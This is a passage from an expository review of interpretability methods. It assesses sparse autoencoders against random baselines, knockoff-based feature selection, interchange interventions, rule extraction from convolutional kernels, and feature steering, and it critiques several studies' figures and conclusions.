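### Random directions in a trained network

In their sanity checks, Korznikov and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and randomised parts of the dictionary. Their "frozen decoder" has random feature directions that never change, so training determines only when each feature fires. Their "frozen encoder" projects the activation onto fixed random directions, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the directions used to reconstruct the activation. In the "soft-frozen decoder", feature directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

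The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The editing test swaps features to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone. Its score averages success at both.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
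| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that random baselines match trained SAEs relies on taking the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but falls 17 points behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but falls 13 points behind on probing with five features. Across two language models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing.

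The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can bring a direction much closer to a useful one than chance would. This version's interpretability score was 0.88, close to the trained dictionary's. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

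The editing results are still a reason for caution. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the cosine with any perpendicular direction to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681. The test uses labelled examples to choose which of the 73,728 features to swap, and this choice may account for much of the score whatever the directions are. On the other two layers, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so neither kind of dictionary edited well there. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails on the target fact and preserves all the others.

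Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 features but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, and explained variance was about 71 percent.

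This shows that a dictionary can rebuild much of an activation from the wrong parts. But the true features would have explained all the variance, so the 71 percent was itself a sign that the dictionary hadn't found them. On a second artificial dataset, with 20 active features, the four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by recovery of the true features. Reconstruction may therefore be a fair way to compare designs, even though a good score doesn't show that a design has found the true features.

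The evidence for vision models is limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared by eye the images that activated trained and random SAEs on CLIP. Some trained features in two layers had clearer meanings, but many in two other layers were ambiguous.

### Decoy features

A good dictionary still produces false leads when someone searches it for features about a topic. If a researcher tests 32,768 unrelated features for a link with sentiment at the usual 5 percent level, about 1,640 will pass by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, which are decoy features with the same correlations as the real ones:

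1. Generate a decoy for every feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but adds no information about the label.
2. Fit one classifier to the features and decoys together.
3. For each feature, compute *W* = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its decoy|.
4. Keep the features with *W* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the smallest value that satisfies

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

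Here *q* is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept. A useless feature is interchangeable with its decoy, so it is as likely to score below the decoy by a given margin as above it. The number of decoys that score at least *t* above their features therefore estimates how many useless features score at least *t* above their decoys.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, which people had labelled positive or negative. He took the 512 most active features of an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia 70M and set *q* to 0.1. The procedure kept 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 decoys won by that margin.

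The guarantee limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so this particular set of 129 could contain more than 10 percent false discoveries, and Enkhbayar ran the procedure with only one random seed. The guarantee also requires decoys that match the distribution of the real features, but he drew them from a normal distribution. Such decoys are almost never exactly zero, whereas one of the features he kept was active on only 5.2 percent of inputs.

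The test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent of the features are noise or spurious correlations. A rejected feature may represent something other than sentiment, or it may duplicate a selected feature, since his classifier tends to put its weight on only one of two nearly identical features. He also calls features misleading if they clearly lost to their decoys, but the method depends on useless features losing about half the time.

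People assigned the labels, so the selected features predict a sentence's sentiment, whether or not the network uses them. Using the network's own answers as labels would bring the test closer to its purpose. Researchers could then apply the test to all 512 kernels in a layer of VGG16, using the norms before thresholding, and build rules only from the kernels that pass. Even then, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, a statistical association wouldn't show that a unit causes the network's answer.

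### Changing a unit and predicting the result

To test whether a unit affects the output, a researcher has to change it inside the network, let the remaining layers run, and compare the new output with the explanation's prediction. In the invented street photograph, "crowd" had a strength of 0.9 and a weight of 2, so switching it off should lower the score for "street" by 1.8. If the score falls by only 0.2, the network hardly uses the feature. If the score for "forest road" also changes, though the explanation gives "crowd" no weight there, the feature has an effect that the explanation leaves out. Interference between overlapping feature directions can also cause these mismatches.

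An interchange intervention replaces a unit's value with the value it has on another input, instead of switching the unit off. Chaudhary and Geiger used this to test whether SAEs separate a city's country from its continent in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024). If an SAE does separate them, replacing Toronto's "country" features with Tokyo's should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. Replacing the "continent" features instead should make the model place Toronto in Asia but still in Canada.

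The experiment used 40 cities that the model knew, and example pairs to learn which units to swap. It tested four public SAEs and the layer's own neurons, and compared them with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new axes from labelled pairs specifically for this task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in layer 1.

| Units | Country swapped: country changes | Country swapped: continent stays | Continent swapped: continent changes | Continent swapped: country stays |
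|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |
| Apollo SAE, version 1 | 84 | 24 | 24 | 81 |
| Apollo SAE, version 2 | 86 | 33 | 32 | 82 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |

Across the layers tested, the OpenAI SAE roughly matched the neurons, at about 70 percent on average, and the other SAEs did worse. Even 70 percent doesn't mean the units mostly separate the two facts. The method swapped 89 percent of the neurons to change the country and 12 percent to change the continent. It probably found nothing better than replacing nearly all of them for the country and nearly none for the continent, and the continent came out right mainly when both cities were on the same continent.

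The success of DAS shows that some directions separate the facts, at least for these cities. Chaudhary and Geiger divided the pairs at random, so most cities in the test pairs also appeared in training pairs. With only 40 cities in a space of 768 dimensions, DAS could have found directions that wouldn't work for a new city.

Reconstruction errors account for some of the SAEs' failures. With the Bloom SAE in place and nothing swapped, the model gave the right country or continent only about half the time. A fairer test of the SAE's features would swap them and then add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

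### Switching a kernel off

The same procedure can test rules. A researcher changes a kernel's output in the network, flips the matching symbol in the program, and checks whether the two still assign the same class:

agreement after a change = (changed inputs on which network and program agree) / (all changed inputs)

Many changes will affect neither the network's output nor the program's, which inflates the rate of agreement between them. The informative cases are those where the program predicts a different class after the change.

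A symbol can be "off" at many different norms, however. The earlier kernel had norms of 2, 4, 9 and 1 and a threshold of 4, so its symbol was true only for the third image. To make it false, a researcher could set that image's map to zero, scale it down to a norm of 4, or replace it with the map from one of the other images. The program makes the same prediction in every case, but the network may not. If the network's output is still "street" at a norm of 4 but changes to "forest road" at a norm of 1, the symbol has merged two states that affect the network differently.

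Setting the map to zero is the simplest choice but the least natural, because the kernel may never output zero on a real photograph. Using maps from real images avoids this problem but also changes where the kernel responds. Scaling the original map keeps the position. A careful test would use several off values of each kind and report how often the network's answer depends on the choice, which would also measure how much information the threshold discards. Turning a symbol on raises the same problem, since "on" covers every norm above 4. ERIC reads the maps of VGG16's last convolutional layer after pooling, which shrinks them, so the researcher should also change them after pooling.

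Townsend and colleagues did not intervene on kernels to test their rules. Ngan and colleagues did remove kernels from their X-ray networks, but they did not compare the networks' new answers with the program's predictions. Removing many kernels at random had little effect, so some rules would probably fail that comparison by predicting a change of class where the network's answer stayed the same.

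### Errors that the program repeats

Rule extraction has some evidence of its own, from mistakes that the extracted program shares with its network. Besides the forest road with few trees, Townsend and colleagues show a street that the program and the network both took for a forest road because trees hid the walls of the houses, and a forest road that both took for a street because it had people and no visible grass. In each case the rule suggests a plausible reason for the network's mistake, but three pictures can't show how often this happens.

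With two classes, the share of common errors follows from published figures:

shared errors = (network's errors + program's errors − disagreements) / 2

In Ngan and colleagues' pleural-effusion experiment, the network was wrong on 4.6 percent of images, the rules were wrong on 6.4 percent, and the two disagreed on 2.1 percent. If all three averages describe the same images, both were wrong on 4.45 percent, so the rules repeated about 97 percent of the network's mistakes. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 0.3 percent of images.

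That is much more than chance, but some images are hard for any classifier, and a faint effusion could mislead two unrelated systems. The right comparison is a second program of similar accuracy, trained on the true labels instead of the network's answers. If that program also repeated 90 percent of the network's mistakes, the 97 percent would mostly reflect difficult images, whereas a figure of only 30 percent would mean that the extracted rules contain real information about this network.

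Even then, shared errors would show that the rules predict the network well in unusual cases, but not that the two reach their answers for the same reasons. In the opening example, the network and the rule might both wrongly answer "street" for a photograph of a stadium with a crowd in front of tall stands, one because of the stands and the other because of the crowd.

### Interpretable features and useful ones

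Steering is a practical form of intervention that adds a feature's direction to the activation to change what a model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

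Wang and colleagues compared every pair of SAEs and found that the more interpretable one was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, a rank correlation of 0.298. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active features, and disappeared in SAEs with 520 or more active features.

They then selected features by their effect. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed. Features with large changes steered much better:

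| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected with an earlier measure of effect | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5 percent over the earlier measure, but the improvement calculated from the averages in the table is about 30 percent. Part of the improvement may also come from trying several groups of features and keeping the one that steered best. Selecting features by their effect clearly helps, but all the scores remain far below the maximum of 2.

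They also report that interpretability no longer matters once they have selected the best features, because its correlation with the improvement was −0.07. But this correlation is with the percentage improvement, not the final score. An SAE that rises from 0.10 to 0.20 improves by 100 percent, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.35 improves by 75 percent and still steers better afterward. More interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, so they could remain better after selection even though their percentage improvement was no larger.

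Features also have uses besides steering. A feature that detects greyness in X-rays could reveal a flaw in the training data even if it can't usefully change the network's output. Still, the weak correlation is a reason not to treat a clear description as a sign of influence. Quirke and colleagues' ablations support this, since most groups of features mattered about equally regardless of their clarity.

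### Discovery and control

Researchers who defend SAEs can accept most of these results. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs miss what training adds. Both groups recommend running random baselines routinely. Poor average steering is also a weaker objection to SAEs if people can find the few features that steer well by measuring their effects.

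SAEs can also be defended as better suited to discovery than to control. DAS separated countries from continents because Chaudhary and Geiger already knew which two facts to look for and had labelled examples of both. An SAE needs no labels, so it suits the kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues favour. For this purpose, a feature only has to give a researcher an idea worth checking by other means, and a false lead wastes time but need not produce a false conclusion. The same defence applies to extracted rules, such as the one that drew attention to greyness in the COVID-19 data.

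This is a good reason not to judge SAEs by steering alone, but they still need to be compared with the baselines. Features for single words are easy to describe but rarely tell anyone something new, and SAEs trained on random networks produce them too. To test discovery separately, two groups of researchers could spend the same number of hours looking for flaws in a network, one with a trained dictionary and one with a frozen decoder. They could then test each suspected flaw with an intervention and count how many are confirmed. A third group could use rules over kernels.
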